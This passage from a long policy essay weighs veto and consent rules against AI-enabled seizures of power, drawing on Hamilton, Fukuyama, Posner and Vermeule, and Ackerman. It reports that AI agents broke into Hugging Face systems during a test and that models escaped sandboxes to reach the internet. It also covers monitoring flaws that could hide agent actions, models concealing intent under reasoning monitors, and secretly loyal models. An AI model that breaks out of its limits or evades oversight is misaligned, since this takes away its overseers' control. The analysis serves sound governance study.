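**Military use of research.** *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes vetoes for the institutions that do AI research. A university committee could stop the transfer or deployment of a system, but not the research or its publication. A veto would require a credible risk of military integration, surveillance aimed at marginalised groups, or violations of international law. The procedure would include appeals and protection against retaliation. Representatives of the communities that a system might harm would have as much decision-making power as the technical experts. Funders could attach similar conditions to their grants.

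Unless the committee had to clear every transfer in advance, a project would go ahead whenever the committee failed to act, which would make the proposal weaker than a required signature. The proposal also would not bind a company or an army that did its own research, so it would stop a seizure of power only if the plotters depended on a university's work.

Sahoo and colleagues use a small mathematical model to argue that voluntary restraint fails. In the model, institutions gain an advantage by being less restrained than their competitors. With the paper's default values, their restraint settles at 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model defines restraint under a veto as whatever level the veto enforces. The model therefore explains why institutions might want a binding rule, but it assumes that the veto works.

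The historical precedents in the paper vary in strength. A biomedical ethics board holds a real veto, since researchers need its approval to begin a study. The International Atomic Energy Agency mostly monitors. Its inspectors can discover and report that a state has diverted nuclear material, but the state does not need their approval to run a reactor. Sahoo and colleagues also acknowledge that hostile actors might capture the new committees.

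### What the measures of 2026 require

Governments and companies adopted or promised several new checks on AI in 2026. Most of them do not require anyone's consent.

In June, President Donald Trump signed an order that lets the federal government examine the most advanced AI systems for national security risks for up to a month before their public release. Newsday (2026) reported that participation is voluntary, so a developer that declines does not have to wait for the government's approval. Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had postponed a signing ceremony because he worried that a similar policy could weaken the country's technological lead.

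In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged him to publish the framework behind the order. The signatories objected to a confidential process that gives the federal government priority access. Their objection also applies to power grabs, since officials who can use a system before others have some of the exclusive access that makes seizing power easier. Congress and the public would find it hard to check which officials had this access and how they used it.

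The White House accord with AI companies is also voluntary, so a company can abandon its commitments without anyone's consent. Illinois's SB 315 relies on audits. An auditor can expose a dangerous practice and make it harder to continue, but has a veto only if the developer must wait for a favourable result.

Some AI companies have promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. These evaluators may notice a secret project much earlier than an auditor who visits once a year. But they have no veto unless the company commits to waiting for their approval, and that veto is weak if the company can withdraw the commitment at any time.

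The European Commission has more legal power than any of these evaluators. Under the EU's AI Act, it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. But developers do not need its approval before putting such a model on the market, so its power is mainly to reverse a release. Losing European customers would hurt a company, but a ban on sales might matter little to someone who planned to keep the most capable system for a small group.

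That difficulty affects the other measures to the extent that they concern public release. The most dangerous use of a model may come months before that, inside the company that built it. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union and found that most could be read to cover a company's use of its own systems. Regulators may therefore have more authority than they use, though authority to inspect a system would not let them veto its use.

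### Rules that leaders can remove

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards on the way to seizing power. Laws are harder to repeal than a company's internal policies, but also harder to pass. Shared authority may last longer, because the people who would lose their share have a reason to defend it, the same motive Madison relied on.

Checks that slow work down are easier to remove. If three signatures delay every experiment by a week, a chief executive can abolish the rule in the name of productivity, and many employees will be glad. Abolishing a ten-minute check would be harder to justify. Forethought therefore calls for research into security measures that slow people down less.

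Safeguards that can be removed may still be useful if most people who might seize power are opportunists. Someone who would use a loyal AI workforce if it were already available might not spend years dismantling the rules against it. Forethought thinks such safeguards might prevent most coup attempts, which is plausible but untested.

Forethought also hopes that leaders will accept strict rules while none of them knows who will be in a position to seize power. They will have less reason to accept such rules once one company or government is clearly ahead, so supporters want to settle the rules early. Supporters also have to choose which acts need consent. If a rule requires more signatures only for the largest training runs, it doesn't affect most researchers, so they have little reason to oppose it. Requiring several signatures for every military order would give commanders a reason to oppose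 the rule from the start.

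## The case for fewer vetoes and faster authority

People who want fewer vetoes argue that a government fails its citizens when it cannot act, and that dividing authority among many people may hide an abuse instead of preventing it. They rarely deny that leaders abuse power. Most of their arguments predate advanced AI and concern presidents, parliaments and courts.

### Hamilton on a single executive

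In *The Federalist 70* (1788), Alexander Hamilton opposed giving the American president a colleague of equal rank, or a council whose consent he would need. He argued that one person can decide quickly and keep a secret, and that every added colleague makes both harder. Hamilton also thought consultation could make people stubborn, because someone who has advised against a plan feels bound in honour to see it fail. He accepted this in a legislature, where quick decisions often do more harm than good and opposition has to end once a law passes. In an executive, he thought, the same opposition can slow a measure from start to finish, which is most dangerous in a war.

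His second reason was that sharing power obscures responsibility. New York's governor shared the power of appointment with a council. When scandalous appointments followed, the governor blamed the council, the council blamed his nominations, and voters could not tell whom to punish. A chief executive who needed three signatures to remove a model's guardrails could say afterwards that three other people had approved.

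Hamilton also denied that a small council makes power safer. He argued that a skilful leader can draw a few people into a common plan, and that together they have more influence than he would have alone. He thought a single ruler would attract more suspicion. In his view, a council would protect the public only if it were too large to conspire, but the councils proposed in his day had six to twelve members.

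This is a serious objection to approval rules that rely on three or five signatories from the same company, but it is weaker when the signatories can only refuse. A chief executive who has to win over two colleagues is no more powerful than one who can act alone, unless the colleagues' approval makes everyone else less suspicious.

Hamilton assumed that the public could see what the executive did and remove him for it. Yet he also counted secrecy among the advantages of a single executive, and a leader whose staff were mostly AI systems could prepare to seize power with hardly anyone to notice. His argument therefore suits a missile defence order, which is urgent and has visible results, much better than a company's quiet decision about whom its next model will obey.

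### Fukuyama on vetocracy

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues that lobbyists benefit when many people can block a decision. In *The Decay of American Political Institutions* (The American Interest, 2013), he defined vetocracy as the process by which American checks and balances make it extremely difficult for electoral majorities to reach collective decisions. In Britain, he wrote, civil servants draw up the budget on the cabinet's instructions, and the House of Commons accepts or rejects it in a single vote, usually within a week or two. In the United States, the budget spends months in congressional committees whose chairs can change it, which gives lobbyists many people worth approaching.

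Fukuyama argues that well-organised groups gain most from having many vetoes. After the financial crisis of 2008, Congress could have capped the size of banks in a law a few pages long. It never considered this, and instead passed hundreds of pages of legislation that left some banks too big to fail. Fukuyama admits that no direct evidence links the banks' donations to particular votes. He infers their influence from the scale of their lobbying, which is plausible but not proven.

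AI companies could use veto points in the same way, so vetoes meant to prevent a power grab could also block a law with that aim. Suppose a bill to limit military AI has to pass three committees and then survive a court challenge. A company that sells such systems could stop the bill by winning at any one of these stages.

A government can remove vetoes without removing rules. AEI, a Washington think tank, published an argument that vetocracy also affects regulators and local governments, but that it differs from the regulation of conduct. For instance, a law against building hidden loyalties into AI models would regulate conduct without making every project wait for someone's consent, though somebody would still need to detect violations.

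Others see value in obstruction. Michael Munger, reviewing Tsebelis's *Veto Players* for the Independent Institute, recalled the *liberum veto* of seventeenth-century Poland, which let a noble end a session of parliament and cancel everything it had decided. Most people blame the veto for Poland's downfall because it left the government too weak to act, but Munger doubts that this is the worst way for a country to fall. He values the rigidity of the American system because he thinks it protects liberty.

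Fukuyama's examples also come from ordinary policy, where voters can dismiss a government that chose badly. He describes elections as the one large formal check on a British government. A leader planning a self-coup might begin with an electoral majority, and would then meet less resistance in a system with few veto players. The American Interest itself later credited checks and balances with restraining some of President Trump's worst instincts, though it still expected vetocracy to cause other problems in the long run.

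In a later essay, *Why American Governments Can't Get Things Done*, Fukuyama wants to reduce veto points and give government agencies real authority. He adds that the country would need new ways to hold that authority accountable, but he doesn't specify them. For military AI, these accountability measures would have to be in place before the vetoes were removed, because a leader who already had a loyal AI workforce could refuse to accept new measures.

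### Posner and Vermeule on emergencies

In *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, the legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule doubt that legislatures and courts can control a government in an emergency. They take from the German jurist Carl Schmitt the idea that these institutions "come too late". Before a crisis, legislators do not know whom an emergency law would help or hurt. This might make the law fair, but it also gives nobody a strong reason to spend time on it. Once the crisis begins, a legislature has too many members and procedures to manage events, so it hands power to the executive and hopes the executive will use it well.

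They tested this account on two American crises. A week after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress authorised the president to use force against those responsible, and the Patriot Act followed in October. In 2008, the House of Representatives first rejected the Treasury's request for about $700 billion to buy troubled assets. After share prices plunged, Congress passed a law granting the core of the request and some additional powers. The Supreme Court did not rule on the merits of a case about the president's counterterrorism powers until 2004. It ruled against the government in 2006 and 2008 but did not order anyone's release.

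Congress kept some influence in both episodes. Posner and Vermeule acknowledge that Congress substantially changed the administration's first proposals in 2001, and in 2008 the House refused once. Legislators could bargain because the president needed their votes for the money and some of the legal powers.

According to Posner and Vermeule, the president's popularity explains his behaviour better than the law does. George W. Bush defied some statutes after the 2001 attacks, when he had public support, and accepted the authority of Congress during the 2008 financial crisis, when he had lost much of that support. This fits their view that politics restrains a president, but the two crises also differed in other ways, and two cases can't show how much each difference mattered.

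In *Tyrannophobia* (2009), Posner and Vermeule argued that the fear of dictatorship is irrational, because the United States has never had a dictatorship or come close to one, and that this fear obstructs necessary reforms. *How Much Deference Should the President Get in Times of Crisis?* summarises the case for deference they made in an earlier book. They accept that presidents make mistakes but see little reason to expect judges or legislators to improve matters.

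The legal scholar Stephen Holmes disagrees. He argues that an executive bound by rules will make better choices in a crisis than one that is not, as Posner reports in *Deference to the executive in the United States after September 11*. A review from the Mises Institute adds that judging a leader's sincerity does not protect voters from one who sincerely holds radically mistaken beliefs.

### Public opinion without human cooperation

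Vermeule (2011), in *The Constitution in 2020*, uses a comparison from the historian Thomas Macaulay to explain how a powerful president could remain under control. The Roman Caesars kept the forms of a republic but ruled through a large standing army. The Tudor monarchs of England faced only weak legal checks, but they could not push oppression too far because they knew an angry nation could overwhelm them. Vermeule thinks the American president partly resembles both, since he commands great forces but has to watch the opinion polls. He also stresses that presidents, unlike Caesars and Tudors, face elections.

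Public opinion, however, restrains a leader only through what people do, such as voting, counting votes, striking or refusing orders. A leader with loyal AI forces and an AI workforce could withstand a strike and stop the vote count. The political constraints would then fail, along with the unwritten veto soldiers have because they can refuse orders.

Vermeule mentions in passing that even the Caesars had to keep their legions loyal. Automation could remove that limit as well.

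The constraints would probably weaken gradually. A leader with a partly automated army would still need soldiers, and workers would have some power over him as long as the economy depended on them. Posner and Vermeule could therefore be right about politics while a country is automating its forces but wrong about what follows. That would be a reason to settle any rules about consent early, while voters and soldiers can still make a leader obey them.

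Vermeule takes reassurance from a finding by Adam Przeworski and his collaborators that no democracy with an average income above about $6,000 in 1995 dollars had become authoritarian. But those countries' armies all needed soldiers. If wealth protects democracy partly because rulers depend on educated workers and willing officials, automation may remove that protection.

He also expects a secure and educated class to scrutinise the president and pay for legal challenges. This may be optimistic even without advanced AI. That class would rely on institutions such as law firms and universities, and Persuasion's *The Hyper-Presidency* describes how Trump tried to cajole both into submission in his second term.

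### Rivals that need no permission

Another concern with AI is that a state or company that needs consent from many parties may lose to a competitor that does not. Fisher and Trump both feared that delay could weaken the American position.

The harm from added vetoes depends on how long the approvals take compared with the lead they put at risk. Suppose an American company is three months ahead of a foreign rival, and four bodies must approve its next model, each taking three weeks. The company waits twelve weeks and loses nearly all its lead if they review the model one after another, but waits only three weeks if they review it at the same time. Faster AI progress makes the problem worse, because the rival can achieve more during the same delay.

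The argument assumes that the rival faces no similar checks and that a few months would make a lasting difference. Its most important and least convincing assumption is that losing to the rival would be worse than the danger the vetoes guard against. A company or government that wins the race may gain the exclusive access that makes a power grab possible, and citizens would gain little from beating a foreign dictatorship if they ended up living under a domestic one.

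Some vetoes also take very little time. A rule that several people must agree before anyone changes whom a model obeys would hardly affect ordinary research. If a law imposes the same checks on every company in a country, the checks don't put any of them at a disadvantage to the others, although foreign rivals may still gain an advantage. States could try to remove that advantage too, through mutual controls such as those Aarne and Petrie describe, but each would need to trust that the others were complying.

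### Elected officials and unelected veto holders

The other objection specific to AI concerns democratic authority. Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, raised it in an interview covered by Angelo (2026) in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*, while commenting on Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Luckey argued that a defence company that goes beyond what legislators and elected leaders decide is replacing democracy with "corporatocracy". He said he would follow the government's decisions about whom he may sell to, whatever they were.

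Luckey applied the same reasoning to Google, which left a Pentagon project for analysing drone footage in 2018 after thousands of employees protested. Supporters of more vetoes would see the protest as the kind of unwritten veto that automation threatens. Luckey thinks such refusals risk giving technology executives more power over foreign policy than the president has. His company sells to the military and benefits when others accept his view, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

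People on the other side of the dispute accept part of this argument. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, objected to "unelected tech executives" deciding how the military conducts itself. Compact's *Big Tech’s War on Democracy* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged in reply that his company is not a democratically elected body. He maintained that AI can undermine democratic values in a narrow set of cases. AI leaders have also worried about one another's power. *The Enlightened Absolutists* describes a 2017 memo in which two of OpenAI's founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, warned Elon Musk that a proposed company structure would let him become a dictator if he chose.

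Critics answer that the people's representatives have not decided the matter. The blog post *What are you going to do, stop me?* argues that Congress has passed no laws on the military use of AI, so the Pentagon's demands rest on executive power alone. The technology writer John Gruber (2026) sympathises with the case against corporate control but complains that Congress is absent from the dispute. The democratic argument is strong when a company defies a law passed by a legislature, but much weaker when a president claims to speak for the voters on a matter that neither they nor their representatives have settled.

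The argument also doesn't apply to every veto, since legislators have their own mandate and judges get their authority from the constitution. Luckey's objection is therefore a reason to choose veto holders carefully, but it doesn't settle how many there should be.

A company's refusal may not be a veto if the government has other sources of AI. OpenAI and Musk's xAI, for example, both agreed to supply the Pentagon. If only one company had a system capable of a task, its refusal would stop the government from using AI for that task, and the company's lack of a democratic mandate would matter far more.

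### Vetoes in one domain, speed in another

Buterin, who proposed the "soft pause" on industrial computing, has also written about the harm that vetoes do. His 2021 essay on the "bulldozer vs vetocracy" political axis contrasts systems in which single actors can do disruptive things without permission with systems in which many people have to agree first. He notes that someone may reasonably want more vetoes in one domain and fewer in another. For example, a person might think that vetoes make it too hard to build in the physical world, while a few companies can change the digital world too easily. Buterin favours strong vetoes over changes to the basic rules of a blockchain, the shared ledger on which a cryptocurrency runs, and more freedom for applications built on it.

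Hamilton made a similar distinction when he wanted a slow legislature and a fast executive. In military AI, this distinction would let one officer order drones to defend a city but require ten signatures to change whom the drones obey. A software update sent during an attack might both repair a security flaw and add a new commander. The officer could release the repair immediately, but adding the commander would still require the ten signatures.

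## The case for fast, temporary and reversible vetoes

If one officer can release an urgent repair but ten people must approve any new commander, all ten still hold a veto, but only over the change that could give somebody control of an army. People who favour fast and temporary vetoes think the number of veto holders usually matters less than when a veto applies, which acts it covers, and what happens by default if nobody does anything.

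The default can reverse the effect of a veto. In the earlier example, a president deployed AI forces without permission, which moved the rule in practice from 4 to 9, and then used his veto to block every law that would have moved it back. If the constitution had treated the deployment as an emergency measure that lapsed after a week, the same disagreement would have returned the rule to 4, and the president would have needed the legislature's consent to keep it at 9.

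### Emergency powers that lapse

The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed such a default in *The Emergency Constitution*, an essay on how democracies should respond to terrorism. *The Constitution in Times of Emergency* (2004), an editor's note in the Yale Law Journal, summarises the idea. After an attack, the president would ask Congress to authorise a state of emergency, and would have to ask again at fixed intervals, needing a larger majority as time passed. In a shorter version for The American Prospect, Ackerman called this mechanism a "supermajoritarian escalator".

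The president could act at once, but could act alone for only a week if the legislature was sitting, or at most two weeks if it was not. The powers would then lapse unless a majority in each chamber voted to continue them for two months. A second two-month extension would need 60% of the votes, a third 70%, and any later extension 80%.

| Date | Who decides | Votes needed in each chamber | Opponents in one chamber who can end it | Powers last until |
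|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | President alone | None | None | 8 March |
| 8 March | Both chambers | 51 | 50 | 8 May |
| 8 May | Both chambers | 60 | 41 | 8 July |
| 8 July | Both chambers | 70 | 31 | 8 September |
| 8 September | Both chambers | 80 | 21 | 8 November |

If 75 members of each chamber supported the emergency at every vote, it would still end on 8 September. The president could not start a new one the next day with a simple majority, because the threshold would come down as slowly as it went up. It would fall to 70% in November, to 60% in January and to a simple majority the following March.

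Ackerman wrote that he had "no stake in these particular details", but he wanted the majorities to grow because an expiry date alone may achieve little if the same majority can keep extending it. Israel limits a state of emergency to one year but lets a simple majority renew it, and Ackerman noted in 2004 that the country had been in one since its creation. He also expected a president who would soon need the opposition's votes to use the powers more carefully. Legislators who disliked the emergency could vote for it at first, when opposing it might look weak, and against it a few months later.

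These votes would be a weak check if only the government knew how it was using its emergency powers. Ackerman therefore wanted opposition parties to hold most seats on the committees overseeing the emergency, and he wanted the government to give those committees immediate access to all documents. Those documents would have to include a record of any orders given to AI forces.

Ackerman took some encouragement from the Roman Republic, which appointed about ninety dictators over three centuries. A dictator could serve for only six months, officials could not appoint themselves, and according to Ackerman nobody overstayed. But that record excludes the later dictators Sulla and Julius Caesar, who revived the title after winning civil wars. The time limit seems to have worked while no dictator had an army that would help him ignore it.

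Several legal scholars objected to the proposal. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, opposed setting the ordinary constitution aside in emergencies. Cole (2004), in *The Priority of Morality*, began with the US government's campaign of preventive detention after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and argued that Ackerman's scheme had a moral blind spot. An expiry date limits how long the government may do something, but some acts are wrong even for a day. Letting AI weapons fire on protesters for two months would be unacceptable however many legislators had to approve a renewal. In his reply, *This Is Not a War*, Ackerman (2004) returned to his main worry, the permanent destruction of fundamental rights.

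A power grab raises a problem that Ackerman deliberately left aside. He assumed that terrorists could kill many people but could not replace the government, so the main danger was a government that stayed too strong afterwards. His rules therefore rely on officials to stop using emergency powers when they lapse. If AI forces obey only the president, a failed vote on 8 September will not stop them unless the machines need a new authorisation to keep operating.

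Even the first week might be too long. Legislators can sometimes act faster, as South Korea's did when they voted against martial law within hours in December 2024, but only if they can still meet. Emergency powers over military AI would therefore need a much shorter initial period. Some powers, such as changing whom the forces obey, should perhaps not be available in an emergency.

### One to stop, many to resume

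Another design makes it easier to stop an action than to start it. Suppose five people supervise training at an AI company: the head of security, the head of safety research, a board member, an outside evaluator and a government inspector. Any of them can halt a training run immediately, but four must agree before it starts or resumes. The rule makes sense if a mistaken halt delays work by a few days while a mistaken start could produce a system that nobody can control or recall.

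OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show how quickly a company can halt work when no one else has to consent. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking skills broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research tasks that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided task by task which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

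OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), named after a model with advanced hacking abilities, says this run restarted on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. The company paused again in September, after one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This was its second halt in three months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), and the company said it expected to pause again in future.

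No outside body ordered these halts. When OpenAI delayed Astra, it told the US government voluntarily, as a White House official confirmed in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also decided alone when to resume training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October and that the company disclosed this on 23 October. The day before the disclosure, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research described flaws they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

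The pauses therefore had only half of the asymmetric design. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. This arrangement doesn't make resuming harder than stopping. It also offers little protection against a power grab by the leaders, since a chief executive who was secretly building a loyal AI workforce would have no reason to order a pause.

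A rule for resuming also needs a standard for judging the request. The Alignment Forum post *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* criticises an earlier case, in which OpenAI withdrew a model from internal use after it escaped its restricted environment, then restored access some weeks later. The company had tested its new safeguards but had not published in advance what they needed to achieve. Its framework required that, if it found critical hacking ability, it halt development until it had specified safeguards that met "a Critical standard". The post calls this requirement circular.

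The post found only one real standard for adequate safeguards, a scale from the research organisation RAND that covers only the security of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The closest thing it found to a general rule for resuming was a scheme by Alaga and Schuett that requires stronger evidence to resume than to pause. This keeps a company from switching back and forth whenever a test result falls slightly above or below a single threshold. But the scheme does not define adequate safeguards for each capability, so four people voting on whether to resume would still have to decide what counts as adequate.

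OpenAI has a smaller asymmetric rule for its own staff. When its monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule is weaker than an automatic stop that takes effect if nobody answers the alert, because someone still has to carry out the pause.

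The most obvious drawback of such rules is that the most cautious or least honest person can halt everything. In the example with five supervisors, a single inspector working for a rival could stop a run and would need only one other supervisor's support to keep it stopped. Letting the halt lapse after a few days unless a second person confirmed it would limit obstruction, but a plotter in a strong position could wait for it to end. How long a halt should last depends on whether a mistaken halt or a mistaken decision to proceed would be harder to undo, so a halt on new military orders might deserve to last longer than one on a routine experiment.

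Stopping also hurts the company that does it. OpenAI reported great expense and research delays. In August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards were strong enough to make a pause unnecessary, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but Axios noted that it withdrew the promise in February 2026. A company that pauses alone may fall behind its rivals, which gives its leaders a reason to resume too early.

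Stopping an AI system can itself be dangerous. OpenAI warns that Astra's safety checks may interrupt legitimate work, including cyberdefense. Halting an AI system that is repairing a hospital's network during an attack would help the attacker. In a coup the problem could be worse. Forethought recommends a remote off-switch for autonomous weapons, controlled by people and hard-coded so that it does not depend on an AI model behaving correctly. But a plotter who controlled the off-switch for loyal AI forces defending a parliament could disable them and use his own. The power to stop defensive forces therefore needs more protection than the power to stop a training run, perhaps a second signature or separate switches for separate units.

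Exceptions for cases where stopping would do harm can nullify the whole rule if they apply whenever something strange happens, because strange events are almost certain during rapid AI progress and are the reason for having the rule. A leader who wants to avoid a veto would also be the most likely person to declare the circumstances exceptional.

Even a narrow and sensible exception can lead to harm. OpenAI switched off its deployment safeguards for the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. OpenAI says later tests suggested that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. An exception is safer if it names particular acts, expires soon and leaves some other protection in place, such as blocking internet access while the usual safeguards are off.

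### Act first and review later

Some work that conspirators could misuse would also suffer badly from any delay. For instance, requiring signatures every time an auditor builds a disloyal model to test detection methods would slow the research meant to expose a plot. Forethought therefore suggests allowing such dual-use work by default, logging it, and having people review it carefully afterwards. Reviewers would compare each experiment with the official duties of the person who ran it. A request for a secretly loyal model would look normal from an auditor but suspicious from a finance director. Projects using a lot of computing power would get a deeper review.

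Later review can also catch misuse that a person approving a single request would miss. Forethought points out that some misuse resembles lawful activity, such as lobbying, and becomes visible only over many sessions. For example, an executive might ask an AI system on Monday for a list of the company's security staff, on Wednesday for their access rights and on Friday for reasons to dismiss five of them. Someone approving each request separately might allow all three, but a reviewer who read the whole week's log would be worried.

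Reviewing an act afterward works if somebody can still undo it when reviewers find it. If reviewers read the logs once a week and need a day to respond, a bad experiment could go unanswered for up to eight days. They can delete the resulting model if it is still on an isolated computer. If it has already trained its successor or been installed in a fleet of drones, deleting the original will not help. Faster AI research leaves less time to reverse an act, so a review schedule that is safe this year may be too slow next year.

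Reviewers also need to know what they are trying to restore. Forethought suggests computing a digital fingerprint of each model immediately after training and storing it in several safe places. If the fingerprint later differs, somebody has changed the model. This could expose tampering after training, but not a loyalty planted during it.

Fisher proposes giving Congress a fast-acting power to suspend payments for the computing that runs the executive's AI once it discovers an abuse, because a month of delay might allow the equivalent of years of democratic subversion. Suspending payments would hurt a government that rents computing from private companies, but it would do little against a president whose AI systems ran on hardware the government already owned, or whose suppliers were willing to wait for their money.

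Courts and legislatures have sometimes taken decades to correct an abuse. The US Supreme Court upheld the wartime measures against Japanese Americans in *Korematsu v. United States*. As Ackerman recounts, a president formally rescinded the detention order only in 1976, and Congress granted compensation in 1988. Such late corrections could condemn the policy and compensate survivors, but they could not undo the years of detention.

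After-the-fact review fails completely when the act under review disables the reviewers. A leader who seizes power controls the courts, the auditors and their logs, and the threat of punishment will not deter him if he expects to win. Storing copies of the logs with the legislature, outside auditors and other governments would make the logs harder to destroy, but the people holding them would still need the power to act on what they read.

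The logs may be incomplete, too. METR and Redwood Research found flaws at OpenAI, including one that could have let AI agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times. This was a pilot review at one company and does not show that any agent hid a plot, but it suggests that a company should test whether its logs are complete before it replaces approvals with later review. Changing whom a model obeys, giving it control of weapons and removing the reviewers' access would still need consent beforehand.

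### Reviewers assisted by AI

Requiring consent beforehand would be less of a burden if the people asked for it could decide faster. AI systems could read thousands of pages of logs, find the few that matter and bring them to a person within minutes. OpenAI already uses a similar system to stop dangerous behaviour during training. Simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass possible problems to more capable AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it watches.

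Fisher wants Congress to have its own AI inspectors, with access to every instruction the executive's AI systems receive and every answer they give. Congress already relies on human inspectors general inside government agencies, but the executive helps choose and manage them. Both branches would vet the AI inspectors, and Congress would get as much computing power as the executive so the inspectors could keep up with its systems.

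Companies might resist inspection to protect their trade secrets. Fisher proposes an AI auditor that forgets everything it saw unless it finds wrongdoing. This could make constant audits more acceptable, but it conflicts with Forethought's point that some misuse emerges only over many sessions. An auditor that forgot Monday's request for a list of security staff would see nothing unusual in Friday's request to dismiss some of them. The auditor might have to keep a limited record, such as who made each request and what type it was.

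The main objection is that the reviewers may depend on the systems they are supposed to check. Forethought warns that if one project is far ahead of the others, its own AI systems might have to carry out the audits, and those systems could have secret loyalties themselves. Better summaries would not help a legislator if the system writing them was helping with the power grab.

Fisher proposes a "trust relay", in which people build and check one AI system by ordinary means, then use it to check the next, and so on. The relay has to begin before companies automate the building of AI, and Anthropic's report that AI wrote most of its code in May 2026 suggests there may be little time. Because a single failure could corrupt every later system, Fisher would run several relays at different organisations and have each system audit the others. That helps only if the systems fail independently. A hidden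 flaw in training data they all share, for example, could defeat every check at once.

AI reviewers can also be wrong even when nobody has corrupted them. According to The Next Web, OpenAI has acknowledged that monitoring a model's reasoning does not eliminate all misbehaviour and can lead the model to hide its intent. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, added that a model's reasoning does not always reflect its motives accurately.

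Human reviewers may become the slowest part of the process. Forethought expects that future AI systems could do a month's thinking, or even a year's, in a day. At that speed, a system would do between 15 hours and a week of thinking in the half hour that OpenAI's staff have to clear an alarm. People could agree in advance to stop some acts automatically, but then a false alarm could interrupt something important before anyone had looked at it.

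One compromise is to let AI stop an action but require people to approve resuming it. OpenAI does something like this for Astra's users. Its monitoring can pause a task automatically, and users of some products may then have to review the action before the task continues. For military orders, the people who approve resuming the action would have to be different from those who gave the order. A faulty AI monitor could still halt actions needlessly or miss a plot, but it could not authorise one.

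## Do more veto holders make a seizure less likely?

The case for any veto, permanent or temporary, rests on the factual claim that a seizure of power is less likely to succeed when more people can stop it. Elected leaders and soldiers have often tried to seize power without AI, and political scientists have compared the attempts that succeeded with those that failed. The failed attempt in South Korea in December 2024 also left a detailed court record.

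### Courts, legislatures and democratic breakdown

In *How democracies prevail*, Boese, Edgell and colleagues (2021) tracked the world's democracies from 1900 to 2019 using the V-Dem research institute's index of electoral democracy, which runs from 0 to 1. They counted a democracy as entering a decline when its score fell by at least 0.01 in one year and at least 0.10 overall. They counted it as breaking down if it became a closed autocracy, or if it became an autocracy that still held elections and stayed that way for at least one election or five years.

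Democratic declines were rare but usually ended in breakdown. In any given year, about 2% of democracies that were not already declining began to decline. Of the 96 declines, 59 began after 1992. By the end of 2019, 84 had ended, 65 of them in breakdown.

Boese and colleagues then examined whether democracies were more likely to avoid or survive a decline when courts and legislatures constrained the executive. Their judicial index measures how independent judges are and whether the executive respects court rulings and the constitution. Their legislative index measures how far the legislature and government agencies oversee the executive. They also controlled for wealth, economic growth, coups, neighbouring countries and past experience of democracy. In the table, a positive number means stronger constraints went with a better chance of avoiding or surviving a decline. The ranges are approximate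 95% confidence intervals.

| Constraint on the executive | Avoiding a decline | Surviving a decline |
|---|---|---|
| Judicial | 1.52 (0.46 to 2.58) | 1.89 (0.52 to 3.26) |
| Legislative | 0.08 (−0.66 to 0.82) | −0.05 (−0.99 to 0.89) |

An example gives some idea of the size of these coefficients, which are not percentages. Democracies in decline avoided breakdown in about 86% of years. The model implies that this figure would be roughly 75% for a country that scored 0.2 lower on the judicial index, which also runs from 0 to 1, if nothing else differed. Judicial constraints made less difference to whether a decline started, since even democracies with moderate constraints nearly always avoided one.

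Boese and colleagues concluded that courts may be the last defense against breakdown, while legislatures can do little once a decline has begun. Their evidence about legislatures is weaker, because the range from −0.99 to 0.89 is consistent with a substantial effect in either direction. In a separate calculation, democracies with stronger legislative oversight were also significantly less likely to be in decline in a given year. This could be because strong legislatures prevent declines or because leaders weaken legislatures once a decline is under way.

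Neither index counts veto players. A country could give five courts the power to annul a president's orders and still score badly if the president ignored all five. The results therefore support constraints that leaders respect, but they don't show what would happen if a country added another veto player.

It is also hard to tell whether strong courts cause democracies to survive. Suppose voters in one country punish any party that attacks judges. Its courts will stay strong and its democracy will survive, both because of the voters. A country without such voters could copy the courts and lose them after the next election. Past experience of democracy was also associated with survival at both stages, as one would expect if courts and elections both become more secure with age.

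To reduce this problem, Boese and colleagues compared each year's outcome with the constraints of the year before. This helps if a leader attacks the courts and the elections within the same year. But if a leader spends three years replacing judges before rigging an election, weak courts will still look like the original cause. Boese and colleagues make no firm causal claims.

### Populist leaders and the partners they needed

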